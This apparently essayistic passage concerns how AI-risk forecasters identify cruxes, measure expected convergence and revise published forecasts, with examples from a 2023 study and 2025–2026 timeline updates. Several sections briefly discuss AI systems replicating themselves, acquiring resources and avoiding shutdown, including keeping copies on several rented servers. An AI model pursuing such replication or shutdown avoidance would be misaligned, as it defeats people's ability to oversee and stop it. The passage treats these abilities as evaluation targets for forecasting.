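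In one of their examples, a concerned participant starts with a forecast of 25% and identifies a crux with a 20% chance of coming true. If it does, the forecast falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the forecast rises to 29.7%. The participant therefore expects to move by about 7.5 percentage points (0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7). The average of the two later forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must still be 25%, because anyone who expected to end up lower on average should already have lowered their forecast.

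The value of information in this example is about 0.013. Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would be worth about 0.244 to the same person, so the crux provides about 5% of the maximum. Rosenberg and colleagues chose these numbers to represent a typical concerned participant's single best crux. In their example for the skeptics, the probability starts at 1% and moves to 3.37% or 0.41%. The average move is less than one percentage point, but the crux provides about 9.5% of the maximum value for that person.

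These results fit Lewis's criticism fairly well. Among dozens of questions selected from 250 ideas, the best one for a typical participant would tell them only a small part of what they wanted to know. However, all the questions except one had to be answerable by 2030, and a forecast for 2100 might depend mostly on what happens after that. Skeptics at 0.1% also can't expect big changes without contradicting themselves, because they could give at most a 10% chance to any discovery that would raise their forecast to 1%.

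### How much closer would it bring two people?

A question can be informative to two people and still leave them just as far apart. The value of discrimination measures how much closer two people expect to be once they know the answer. If their forecasts are *a* and *b*, their disagreement is

D(a, b) = K(a, b) + K(b, a)

and the value of discrimination is their disagreement now minus their expected disagreement afterwards:

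VOD = D(a, b) − [w × D(a₁, b₁) + (1 − w) × D(a₀, b₀)]

As before, the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for yes and no. The weight *w* combines the two people's probabilities that the crux will come true, using the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means they expect to converge, and a negative one means they expect to move apart.

By this measure, the best shared crux was very similar to Ruth and Anil's. The question was whether ARC Evals (now METR), a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading systems can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being deactivated. One of the two versions of this question was the crux that would most reduce disagreement for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant.

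The pair in the middle of the ranking, under the aliases Blake and Yael, began 22.7 percentage points apart, with forecasts of 0.2% and 22.9%. Blake, the skeptic, gave the crux a 15% chance and would hardly have moved either way. Yael gave it a 31.5% chance and would have moved to 30.5% if it resolved yes and 19.4% if it resolved no. The gap would have grown to 30.3 points after a yes and shrunk to 19.2 after a no.

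Rosenberg and colleagues report that the pair's expected gap would fall from 22.7 to 21.5 points, a reduction of 5.35%. That percentage comes from the logarithmic measure, and they seem to have applied it to the gap in points. Using their compromise probability of 22.2% to weight the two possible gaps directly gives an expected gap of 21.7 points. Either way, the best crux that 22 people found in two months would narrow the gap by about one point.

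Even that point depends on whose probability is right. The expected gap stays at 22.7 if Yael's 31.5% is right, because she can't expect her own forecast to fall on average and Blake's barely moves, but it falls to 20.9 if Blake's 15% is right. So the expected gap narrows only if Yael has overestimated the chance of a yes. This is why CFAR requires partners to disagree about the crux itself. Another pair, Flint and Riley, put the chance of the same event at 1% and 55%, and the crux would resolve about 23% of their disagreement on the logarithmic measure.

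### The cruxes on each side

The table gives each group's median answer to each of six questions. Each median is calculated separately, so the figures in a row may be inconsistent in ways that one person's forecasts should not be.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Forecast if yes | Forecast if no | Skeptics: chance | Forecast if yes | Forecast if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find replication, resource acquisition and shutdown avoidance | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
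| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their forecasts | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Median superforecaster reaches at least 5% | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Major powers declare war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| Top superforecasters expect a technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |

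The groups were mostly uncertain about different things. A theoretical solution to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the right goals, would nearly eliminate the concerned group's worry but would leave the median skeptic's forecast unchanged. News about extinction-level weapons would matter to the skeptics, who doubted that anything could kill everyone, but not to the median concerned participant.

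Some familiar subjects of debate turned out to be poor cruxes. The median person in either group found no value in knowing whether American economic growth averages at least 4% a year or whether the government requires testing of AI systems before release. Many participants thought 4% growth was too ordinary to reveal much about AI.

One longer-range question, whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, was highly informative to the concerned group. But participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 would become more worried, eight would become less worried and four wouldn't change their forecasts. Some thought it would prove that people could control powerful AI, and others thought it would prove that dangerous AI was near. Two people with these opposite views might agree that growth is the crucial question and end up further apart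 in their forecasts when they learn the answer.

With so few participants, the exact ranking of many cruxes is unreliable. When Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly resampled the participants, the order of most of the skeptics' lower-ranked questions was largely noise, but the question about superforecasters still ranked above each of the others in about three-quarters of the samples.

### When peers change their minds

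For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was about people like themselves. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five alignment researchers, including Ngo and Christiano, had halved their forecasts. The median participant put its value at 2.43% of the maximum. For the skeptics, it was whether superforecasters had become more worried, with a median value of 1.15%.

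Neither group trusted the other's authorities as much as its own. The median skeptic would learn nothing from the alignment researchers, and seven of the nine skeptics who answered that question wouldn't change their forecasts. One explained that these researchers thought very differently and hadn't been persuasive so far, so it might not be persuasive if the researchers later changed their minds. The concerned group would learn something from the superforecasters (0.43%), though much less than from their own experts.

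The most divisive question in the study was whether alignment researchers would halve their forecasts. Riley, whose forecast was 30%, would lower it to 15% if they did and raise it to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, whose forecast was almost zero, wouldn't change hers either way. Both expected that the researchers wouldn't halve their forecasts, so Riley and Claire would probably end up further apart.

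Conformity could produce this pattern, because people find it easier to change their minds when respected colleagues go first. Evidence could also produce it, because if three of those five researchers became half as worried, someone would probably have made real progress on alignment. A concerned participant in 2023 had no other way to account for that unknown discovery in a forecast. The pattern could also come from people simply thinking their own side reasons better.

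Organizers could separate the two explanations by changing the hypothetical question. They might ask participants to suppose that the researchers had revealed their change of mind only in a secret ballot, and that only the participant knew the result. Following the majority would then bring no social reward, so any remaining change in the participant's forecast would have to come from treating the researchers' views as evidence. Organizers might also ask participants to imagine having read the researchers' reasons and found them weak. Someone who would still lower their forecast is probably not relying on those reasons.

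If conformity does play a large part, a whole camp can get stuck. Suppose each of the five researchers privately wants to halve their forecast but will do so publicly only after two others have. Nobody goes first, and outsiders who are waiting for three of them to revise their forecasts conclude that nothing has changed. An anonymous poll of the five would solve this more easily than another debate.

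### A crux as a promise

People who write down a crux before anyone knows the answer can later change their forecast without seeming inconsistent. In the model of a reported forecast, others come to expect the forecast that the person promised instead of the old one. Suppose Ruth has publicly promised to go from 25% to 19% if evaluators find nothing by 2030. If they have found nothing by then, people will expect 19%, and she would have to explain staying at 25%.

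If Ruth has no wish to please anyone, weighs honesty and consistency equally (λ = 1), and now believes 19%, she would report (19 + 25) / 2 = 22% without the promise and 19% with it. But the promise can also produce a false change. If she still privately believes 25%, perhaps because she has noticed a flaw in the question, she reports (25 + 19) / 2 = 22% to keep her word. Organizers should therefore still ask for her forecast in private.

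Participants in the 2023 study made only half of such a promise. They stated what their forecasts would be if the answer was yes, and Rosenberg and colleagues calculated what they would be if it was no from the other numbers. In the 25% example, the calculated forecast is (25 − 0.2 × 6.2) / 0.8, or 29.7%. The calculation is correct for anyone whose forecasts are consistent, but nobody can hold participants to a number they never stated. This matters most for the replication crux, because both groups thought a no was more likely and most of the expected convergence depended on that answer. A registered crux should include both forecasts, and each person should confirm that they accept them.

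People also need enough time to think before promising how they would update. When participants spent ten minutes considering how their forecast would change if AI caused two increasingly deadly or costly disasters by 2030, the median concerned participant said it would rise to 37%. When they spent about an hour on almost the same question, the median answer was 17%, lower than their current forecast. Some may have reasoned that early disasters would make governments act. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. A promise based on the ten-minute answer would have committed many of them to changing their forecast in a direction they no longer thought sensible.

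The most obvious way to evade a registered crux is to dispute whether it came true. A system that keeps copies on several rented servers, so that shutting one down leaves the others running, might count as able to avoid being deactivated. Or the question might require the system to break into secured computing centers and hide there, which is much harder. The study's criteria require a demonstration in real-world conditions or a close simulation, but otherwise leave the standard for "effective" abilities to the evaluator. Anil could accept that evaluators had said yes and still argue that their standard was low.

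Some of these objections are reasonable, and people can state them in advance. One skeptic, under the alias James, listed several reasons why a yes might not mean disaster. The abilities might be barely sufficient or appear only in tests, the system might lack any tendency to harm people or any ability to improve itself, and people would probably respond with stronger safeguards. Because James gave these reasons before the answer was known, they wouldn't be excuses if he used them later. Stating them early would also let a concerned partner propose a stricter question that his objections didn't cover.

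People may imagine different events when they answer the same question. A skeptic who thinks dangerous AI is unlikely may assume that the question would resolve yes only on a technicality, while a concerned participant pictures a system defying a government. Both might respond the same way to the same event. Organizers could test this by describing a mild case and a serious case and asking participants what they would forecast after each.

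It also matters who chooses the judges. The concerned team alone would choose them for the question about a theoretical solution to alignment, while the two camps would nominate equal numbers of forecasters to settle any ambiguity in one about American regulation. A skeptic could dismiss the first panel's decision much more easily.

Registering in advance what would change your mind is most useful where each side expects the other to be surprised. When Rosenberg and colleagues combined the skeptics' conditional forecasts on the replication crux with the concerned group's higher probability that the answer would be yes, the skeptics' median value of information became more than a hundred times as large. If the concerned group is right about the tests, skeptics will learn far more from them than they expect, and may be glad they wrote down beforehand that they would respond.

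### The replication crux in 2026

The question about replication and shutdown runs until the end of 2030. As of October 2026, neither METR nor any similar group appears to have publicly concluded that leading systems have all three abilities in the sense the study required. Evidence about one ability wouldn't be enough. In *RepliBench* (2025), for example, Britain's AI Security Institute tested the steps of replication separately. Models could do many of them, such as starting copies of themselves on rented computers, but struggled with others, such as passing identity checks. Systems have become much more capable since then, so those results are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

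The lack of a positive finding so far should not have changed forecasts much. Suppose someone with Yael's numbers thought a yes was equally likely at any time before the deadline. After more than three years without one, they should lower the chance of a yes from 31.5% to about 19%, and their forecast of catastrophe from 22.9% to about 21.5%. If they had expected most of the danger to come late in the decade, they should have changed their forecast even less. And if they had seen systems come close to passing the tests, they might reasonably have become more worried.

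No follow-up survey of the 22 participants seems to have been published. Rosenberg and colleagues planned to compare the groups' short-range forecasts with events in 2030, but surveying the participants again would instead test whether people change their minds as they said they would. For every crux a participant answered, the organizers already have the forecast that person said they would make if it resolved yes. As each question resolves, they could privately ask for new forecasts and compare them with what the same people said in 2023. Someone who ignored a result they had called important might have had a good reason, or might have found it hard to change their mind.

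## Revising a published forecast without losing face

An expert who has privately changed their mind still has to publish the new number. Forecasters can make this less embarrassing by, for example, revising on fixed dates, numbering their models or naming an outside cause for the change. In several experiments, audiences thought better of people who admitted an error than of people who held out, but most of those audiences were strangers with nothing at stake. Forecasters can also use the same methods to move away from a mistake without admitting it.

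### Do audiences punish a change of mind?

People may reasonably take consistency as a sign of ability. In *Preferences for Consistency*, the economists Falk and Zimmermann (2011) proposed a model in which people stay consistent to show "personal and intellectual strength". In their first experiment, they found that people valued consistency in others and that those being judged expected this. Their later paper, *Consistency as a Signal of Skills*, reports that consistent people tended to be more skilled.

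Revising a forecast can make a forecaster look less skilled. Suppose half of all forecasters are skilled, and that skilled forecasters revise 20% of their answers while the others revise 60%. Someone who sees a forecaster revise an answer should lower the chance that this forecaster is skilled from 50% to 25%. That inference is reasonable when everything needed for the right answer is available from the start, because a revision then means that the first answer was wrong. But new evidence about AI arrives every few months, and a forecaster who never revises may have stopped looking at it.

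*The self-presentational consequences of upholding one's stance in spite of the evidence* (John, Jeong and colleagues, 2019) reports on a competition in which 84 startup founders pitched to investors, who sometimes contradicted them with facts. Only 20 founders backed down, and their odds of reaching the final were 5.87 times those of the other founders. With 22 finalists, this means about 11 of the 20 who backed down reached the final (55%), compared with about 11 of the 64 who didn't (17%). The founders who backed down may have had better businesses, so John and colleagues followed up with experiments.

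In one experiment, 311 people read about a founder whose profit projections left out labor costs. Half read that he corrected the figure, and half read that he insisted he was right. In another experiment, 645 people judged someone who had either changed or kept a view on whether the death penalty deters crime. The question was presented either as factual, with a research study as the contrary evidence, or as a matter of opinion, with only another participant's disagreement as contrary evidence. The table gives average ratings, where higher means more favorable.

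| What people rated | Changed their mind | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Founder should advance | 4.95 | 3.45 |
| Founder's intelligence | 5.13 | 3.97 |
| Founder's confidence | 4.50 | 5.65 |
| Good judgment, factual question | 4.72 | 3.81 |
| Good judgment, matter of opinion | 3.74 | 4.60 |

The contrast between facts and opinions matters most for AI risk. A researcher who lowers a forecast after a new test result is like someone who gave way to a study. The skeptic in the 2023 project who doubled their forecast because most other people's were higher was closer to giving way to opinion, and an audience might think less of them for it. But deferring to a well-informed group can be sensible.

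How people judge an expert who changes their mind also depends on what they want from the expert. In one study, 186 people chose between two job candidates, one of whom had changed their mind. For an engineering job, 73% preferred that candidate, but for a job as a motivational speaker, only 49% did. An AI expert who advises a laboratory may therefore benefit more from changing their mind than one who campaigns on television.

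Most people could predict these impressions, so John and colleagues suspected that people avoid changing their minds for fear of embarrassment. In their last experiment, 816 people took a position, read evidence against it and decided whether to switch. About 56% switched when they expected one stranger to see the decision, and 51% when they expected 20. This is weak evidence, since a plain comparison of the two percentages gives a p-value of about 0.10. The published result (p = 0.022) comes from a regression whose coefficients seem to imply that audience size mattered under only one of the two payment schemes.

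Another reason to wait for replications is that one of John's co-authors is Francesca Gino. *About 'Many Co-Authors'*, by Bazerman, Minson and colleagues, explains that concerns about data tampering led Harvard University to request the retraction of four articles she co-authored. Harvard made the request in 2023. Gino has denied wrongdoing, and this paper wasn't among the four.

Audiences judge a change of mind more harshly when the original position was a moral one. In 2017 Tamar Kreps, Kristin Laurin and Anna Merritt published 15 experiments with more than 5,500 Americans, which Medical Xpress' *Mind changing can be risky* (2017) summarizes. Participants read about political or business leaders who had changed their minds. They thought leaders who had first argued on moral grounds were more hypocritical than those who had argued on practical grounds, and usually less effective and less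 worthy of support. The researchers found no way to remove the charge of hypocrisy. But when leaders blamed outside forces or described a transformative experience, participants no longer thought them less effective or less worthy of support.

These experiments mostly compared two kinds of people who changed their minds, so they don't show how much either kind lost by changing. They do suggest that a researcher who has said "there's a 25% chance of disaster" can revise more easily than one who has said that building such systems is wrong, though many people who work on AI risk have said both.

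Scientists seem to expect harsher judgment than they would give. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another team had failed to replicate a finding. Some imagined a finding of their own, and others somebody else's. They rated the damage to the scientist's reputation, on a scale from 1 to 5 with higher meaning worse, at 2.87 for themselves and 2.24 for a colleague. They also rated the damage lower for a colleague who posted "it looks like I was wrong" (2.09) than for one who kept defending the finding (2.38).

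When scientists imagined themselves in the same position, they expected an admission to make almost no difference (2.85 with it and 2.90 without). They clearly overestimated the damage from a failed replication. The evidence that they misjudged the effect of admitting it is weaker, because their error was statistically significant on only one of four measures, suspicion of the scientist's other work. People may also be more generous in a five-minute survey than on a hiring committee. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* cites research on how Americans judge scientists whose findings fail to replicate, and suggests that scientists' fears "may be well-founded".

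In all of these experiments, the people judging had little reason to prefer the old position. A safety researcher who lowers a risk estimate from 25% to 2% has colleagues who prefer the old estimate, and some of their jobs depend on it. An investor's admiration for a founder who corrects a spreadsheet is weak evidence of how those colleagues would react.

### What forecasters' records show

Economic forecasters publish revisions on a timetable, so researchers can check whether they revise too little. A forecaster who has something to lose by admitting a mistake will move only part of the way toward what the new evidence supports. *Are forecasters reluctant to revise their predictions?* (2006), by Gebhard Kirchgässner and Ulrich Müller, tests for this in 35 years of joint forecasts by Germany's economic research institutes and finds "some evidence" that new forecasts stayed too close to old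 ones.

Forecasters who hold back part of a revision to stay consistent with their last forecast tend to revise in the same direction several times. Suppose the institutes have forecast growth of 1.3%, and one piece of news lowers their belief to 0.1%. If they weigh honesty and consistency equally (λ = 1 in the model) and nothing else happens, they will report 0.7%, then 0.4%, then 0.25%. Anyone who sees the first cut can predict the next one. If the institutes had taken in all the news at once, their later revisions would average zero. A run of revisions in the same direction is therefore a warning sign, although it can also occur because the news keeps getting worse.

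The institutes have sometimes revised their forecasts much faster than this. In spring 2024, they cut their growth forecast for that year from 1.3%, the figure they had published the previous fall, to 0.1% in one step (DIW Berlin, *Joint Economic Forecast Spring 2024*, 2024). The older pattern may also have causes other than embarrassment. Several institutes have to agree on each joint forecast, and the old figure is an obvious compromise.

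Good forecasters revise often. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 515 people who forecast 481 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015 without seeing one another's answers. On average, they made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points when they revised. Superforecasters, whom the researchers analyzed separately, made an average of 5.1 forecasts per question and moved by 11 points.

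Atanasov and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, a penalty that runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong answer. The figures below are their estimates for an untrained forecaster who was otherwise average.

| Habit | Low | Brier score | High | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Size of each revision | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
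| Share of forecasts that re-enter the old number | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

People who made small revisions were accurate mainly because their first forecasts were good and needed little correction, rather than because small steps improve forecasts. When Atanasov and colleagues simulated revisions 20 to 30% larger, the final forecasts became very slightly more accurate. Frequent revisers, by contrast, started out no better than anyone else and improved as they went along.

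On questions where evidence keeps arriving, audiences should see frequent revision as a sign of skill, though a single large revision does suggest a poor first forecast. People can learn to revise more often. Forecasters randomly assigned to an hour of training later made smaller, more frequent revisions and were more accurate, according to Scientific American. But half the questions closed within 81 days, and none of the forecasters had a public reputation tied to a forecast. An AI expert revising a forecast for 2100 gets much weaker feedback and has a much larger audience.

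Forecasters can also avoid revising by explaining a failure away. Philip Tetlock spent years collecting such explanations from political experts. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes two classic ones, that the predicted event almost happened and that it will happen eventually. Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) lists others, including that an unforeseeable shock intervened and that the error was the right one to make because underestimating the danger would have been worse.

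In a debate about AI, someone who predicted a disaster that didn't come could say that warnings prevented it, that it is merely late, or that exaggerating was safer than being complacent. A skeptic who was surprised by AI progress could say that the new systems only look capable. Any of these defenses might be true, but everyone whose forecast fails can offer one, so they don't help an observer tell who was nearly right.

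### Ways to make revising easier

A fixed revision date makes a new number less newsworthy. If experts publish a forecast only when they change their minds, each publication amounts to admitting a mistake. Germany's economic research institutes publish theirs twice a year whether or not anything has changed, so readers expect a different figure. A shared date would also help researchers who would revise if others did, because nobody has to go first. However, people may re-enter the old number out of habit. Atanasov and colleagues found that re-entering an old forecast was weakly associated with inaccuracy.

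Numbering the versions of a model makes an error feel less personal to the forecaster. "Version 2 gives a later date than version 1" is easier to write than "I was wrong", and readers are used to software improving. The revision is also more informative if the forecaster keeps the old version available and says what changed. If the old version is deleted, readers can't tell whether the forecaster improved the model or backed away from an earlier claim.

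Publishing a forecast as a range can make it less embarrassing to revise. Kellogg Insight's *Surprising Role of Surprise in Hypocrisy* reports that the more certainty someone expresses, the more surprising and hypocritical a later contradiction seems. A researcher who has published "10 to 35%" can move from 25% to 15% without contradicting the published forecast, but readers may never learn of the change. A researcher who also publishes a best estimate keeps some of the protection and still has to show the change.

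Small steps also attract less attention than one large one. They are honest when the evidence arrives in small pieces, but a forecaster who already believes 15% and plans to take three years to publish that number is being dishonest. Frequent changes can annoy people who don't think like forecasters. *No gender bias in voter reactions to political flip-flopping, study finds* (Dolan, 2024) describes research in Flanders in which politicians who often changed their positions got less favorable ratings.

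Naming an outside cause lets forecasters say that the world changed rather than that they misjudged it. DIW Berlin's *Joint Economic Forecast Spring 2026* (2026) reports that the German institutes cited the energy shock from the war in Iran when they forecast only 0.6% growth for 2026. In IHS's *Joint Economic Forecast Fall 2023* (2023), however, an economist explained a cut of 0.9 percentage points mainly by saying that industry and consumers were recovering more slowly "than we expected in spring", which treats the earlier forecast as mistaken.

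An acceptable reason can change what people are willing to say even if it doesn't change what they believe. In *Justifying Dissent* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American liberals whether they would post a tweet opposing defunding the police. All had seen an article with evidence that defunding would increase violent crime, but only some could post a tweet implying they had read it before taking their position. Those people were more willing to post, and others judged them less harshly.

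This suggests that having a reason to revise lowers the weight people put on consistency, which is good for anyone who wants honest forecasts. Ruth, who privately believes 15% and used to say 25%, reports 20% when that weight, λ, is 1. If a respected new study gives her a reason to revise and λ falls to 0.25, she reports 17%. But the reason she gives may not be the one that persuaded her. SPSP, a society of social psychologists, advises people who contradict themselves to describe the compelling arguments they encountered. Someone who was only trying to please a critic could follow the same advice.

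Experts could also revise their forecasts in an anonymous round, as a Delphi panel does, and then each decide what to release under their own name. This could let them discover that several colleagues have changed their forecasts too. The round may work better if nobody hands in a signed draft first, since Deutsch and Gerard's students resisted changing answers they had written down.

Forecasters have less need to save face when audiences give them credit for admitting errors. Psychologists tried to encourage this with the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which invited researchers to explain publicly why they no longer trusted one of their own findings and to take responsibility for the error. The statements appeared together, so no contributor stood out as the only one who had been wrong. A similar collection on AI risk could include equal numbers of skeptics and concerned researchers, each describing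 a forecast or argument they had abandoned, so that neither side would seem to have conceded. The volunteers would probably be people who risk little by admitting a mistake, such as professors with secure jobs.

### AI timelines in 2025 and 2026

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasting group, has used several of these devices at once. Its experience also shows how hard it is to revise a date that has become famous. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By the time they published it, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. The title therefore gave readers a date already earlier than his median, and his later move to the end of 2030 looked like a bigger revision than it was.

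The group then published the AI Futures Model, which forecasts a more specific milestone called the Automated Coder. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for it was late 2029. About three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. It also announced a tentative plan to publish updates every quarter.

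These dates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones for AGI, because a company could automate its programming before AI matches top experts at everything else. A reader who sees "2028", "2030" and "2028" in successive headlines might think Kokotajlo had gone back to his original forecast, when the first two are for AGI and the last is for automated coding. Changing the milestone can make a forecast clearer, but it also makes the record harder to follow. The group could avoid this confusion by still publishing the old forecast beside the new one.

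The AI Futures Project published its next update late. It said it had been busy publishing another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and a post on regulation, and had needed time to change and document the model. It reported that its timelines had become slightly shorter, that its model and evidence had improved, and that it felt "somewhat more confident". A regular schedule should produce uneventful revisions like this one. The delay was harmless in itself, but a forecaster who can postpone an update can also hold back bad news until a more convenient time.

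Public reactions depended partly on the direction of the change. In 2025, when Kokotajlo's date moved later, the Irish Examiner and Marcus both treated the change as a retreat. In 2026, when it moved earlier, AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) presented the change as news about AI. Two websites and a newspaper are a small sample, but the pattern is plausible because a move toward a more dramatic forecast doesn't look like backing down. This pattern could discourage people who have warned about AI from publishing revisions that would reassure the public.

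Readers who know the subject seem more relaxed about revisions. Below the LessWrong copy of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one commenter quoted their earlier statement that they stood between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then wrote that it "isn't that accurate". They were close to Lifland on automated coding and expected some later milestones to take longer. They added that their views "aren't that stable on reflection". That is much easier to admit on a forum where people discuss timelines all the time than in a newspaper interview.

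Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly surveyed a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters and published summaries of their answers. Panelists can change their minds without anyone outside the institute noticing, and readers still learn that the group's median has shifted. But the median can also fall because panelists with higher estimates skipped a survey, even if everyone who answered gave the same number as before. The institute can rule this out by reporting the change among people who answered both times.

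### News or argument?

Most of these revisions are weak evidence about whether people change their minds when someone argues with them. Forecasters who see a new AI system do something they didn't expect have reason to revise even if they never speak to a critic. The 2025 and 2026 updates show that experts with public reputations will revise a date in response to news, but not that the same people would concede an argument about whether advanced AI would be dangerous.

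Some reasons given in the updates combine new evidence with a change in method. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* lists as its first reason a switch to version 1.1 of METR's time horizons, which estimate how long a task AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. A new version changes how capability is measured as well as adding results, so a forecast can move even if AI systems are exactly as capable as the forecaster thought. The commenter on LessWrong gave the clearest example of a revision without new evidence, attributing it mostly to thinking more carefully about what their views should be.

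A forecaster with a quantitative model can separate the effect of news from the effect of revising the model. Suppose the old model gives a median of December 2029 with the old data and June 2029 with the new data, and the new model gives June 2028 with the new data. News accounts for six months of the change and the revised model for twelve. Running the new model on the old data first could give a different split, so a careful forecaster would report both. A forecaster without a model could still write down, before reading anyone else's criticism, how far recent events alone had moved their estimate.

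Experts who revise a forecast have a motive to misstate their reasons. If an audience respects people who respond to facts more than people who give way to someone else's opinion, an expert who lost an argument will prefer to cite the latest AI release as the reason. Naming the critic who made the argument would correct this and give critics a reason to argue well.

### Can forecasters drift without admitting error?

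A forecaster could combine these devices to avoid ever admitting that a forecast had failed. They could publish a wide range, move it back by a few months each quarter and attribute each change to a new model version. Over five years, a prediction of AGI by 2027 could become a prediction of AGI by 2035. Some of the experts Tetlock studied did the same thing less gradually, by saying that an event they had predicted was merely late.

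The usual reply is that people should score dated forecasts, but some scoring methods let forecasters escape their early mistakes. Suppose someone says for 18 months that there is a 60% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2028, then lowers this to 10% for the last six months, and none arrives by then. On the version of the Brier score that Atanasov and colleagues used, the last forecast alone earns an excellent 0.02. But in their tournament, each forecast counted every day until the forecaster replaced it, so an early mistake stayed in the score however gracefully the forecaster corrected it. This person would get about 0.55, while someone who said 30% throughout would get 0.18.

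This method also rewards revision. If the same person had stayed at 60% to the end, they would have scored 0.72. A forecaster who cares about the score should revise as soon as they change their mind, and can point to the better score when someone mocks them for revising.

A median date alone isn't enough to score a forecaster, because it amounts to a 50% forecast that the event will happen by that date, which scores 0.5 whatever happens. Forecasters need to publish probabilities for several dates, such as a 10% chance by the end of 2027 and an 80% chance by the end of 2035. These probabilities would also show whether a later median reflects a mistake. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance each year, given that the event hasn't happened yet, always has a median about six and a half years away. Their median moves a year later every year, even though their yearly estimate never changes.

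Forecasters can also have good reasons to widen a range. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked whether another year of data should reduce the uncertainty in the group's forecasts. The reply was that it should on average, but that the uncertainty could grow if AI appeared to be further away, because the remaining possibilities would be spread over more years. Readers need the old forecasts to distinguish this from evasion, so the group's list of Kokotajlo's past medians is more valuable than any single update.

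Scoring works less well for the forecasts people argue about most. We may never see a company choose between its engineers and its AI systems, so someone would have to judge whether the Automated Coder had arrived, and a forecaster could dispute that judgment. A timeline forecast also has only one outcome, so its score could reflect luck rather than skill. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to affect its author's reputation, so forecasters will have to build their records on nearer questions, such as the crux that Ruth and Anil agreed on.
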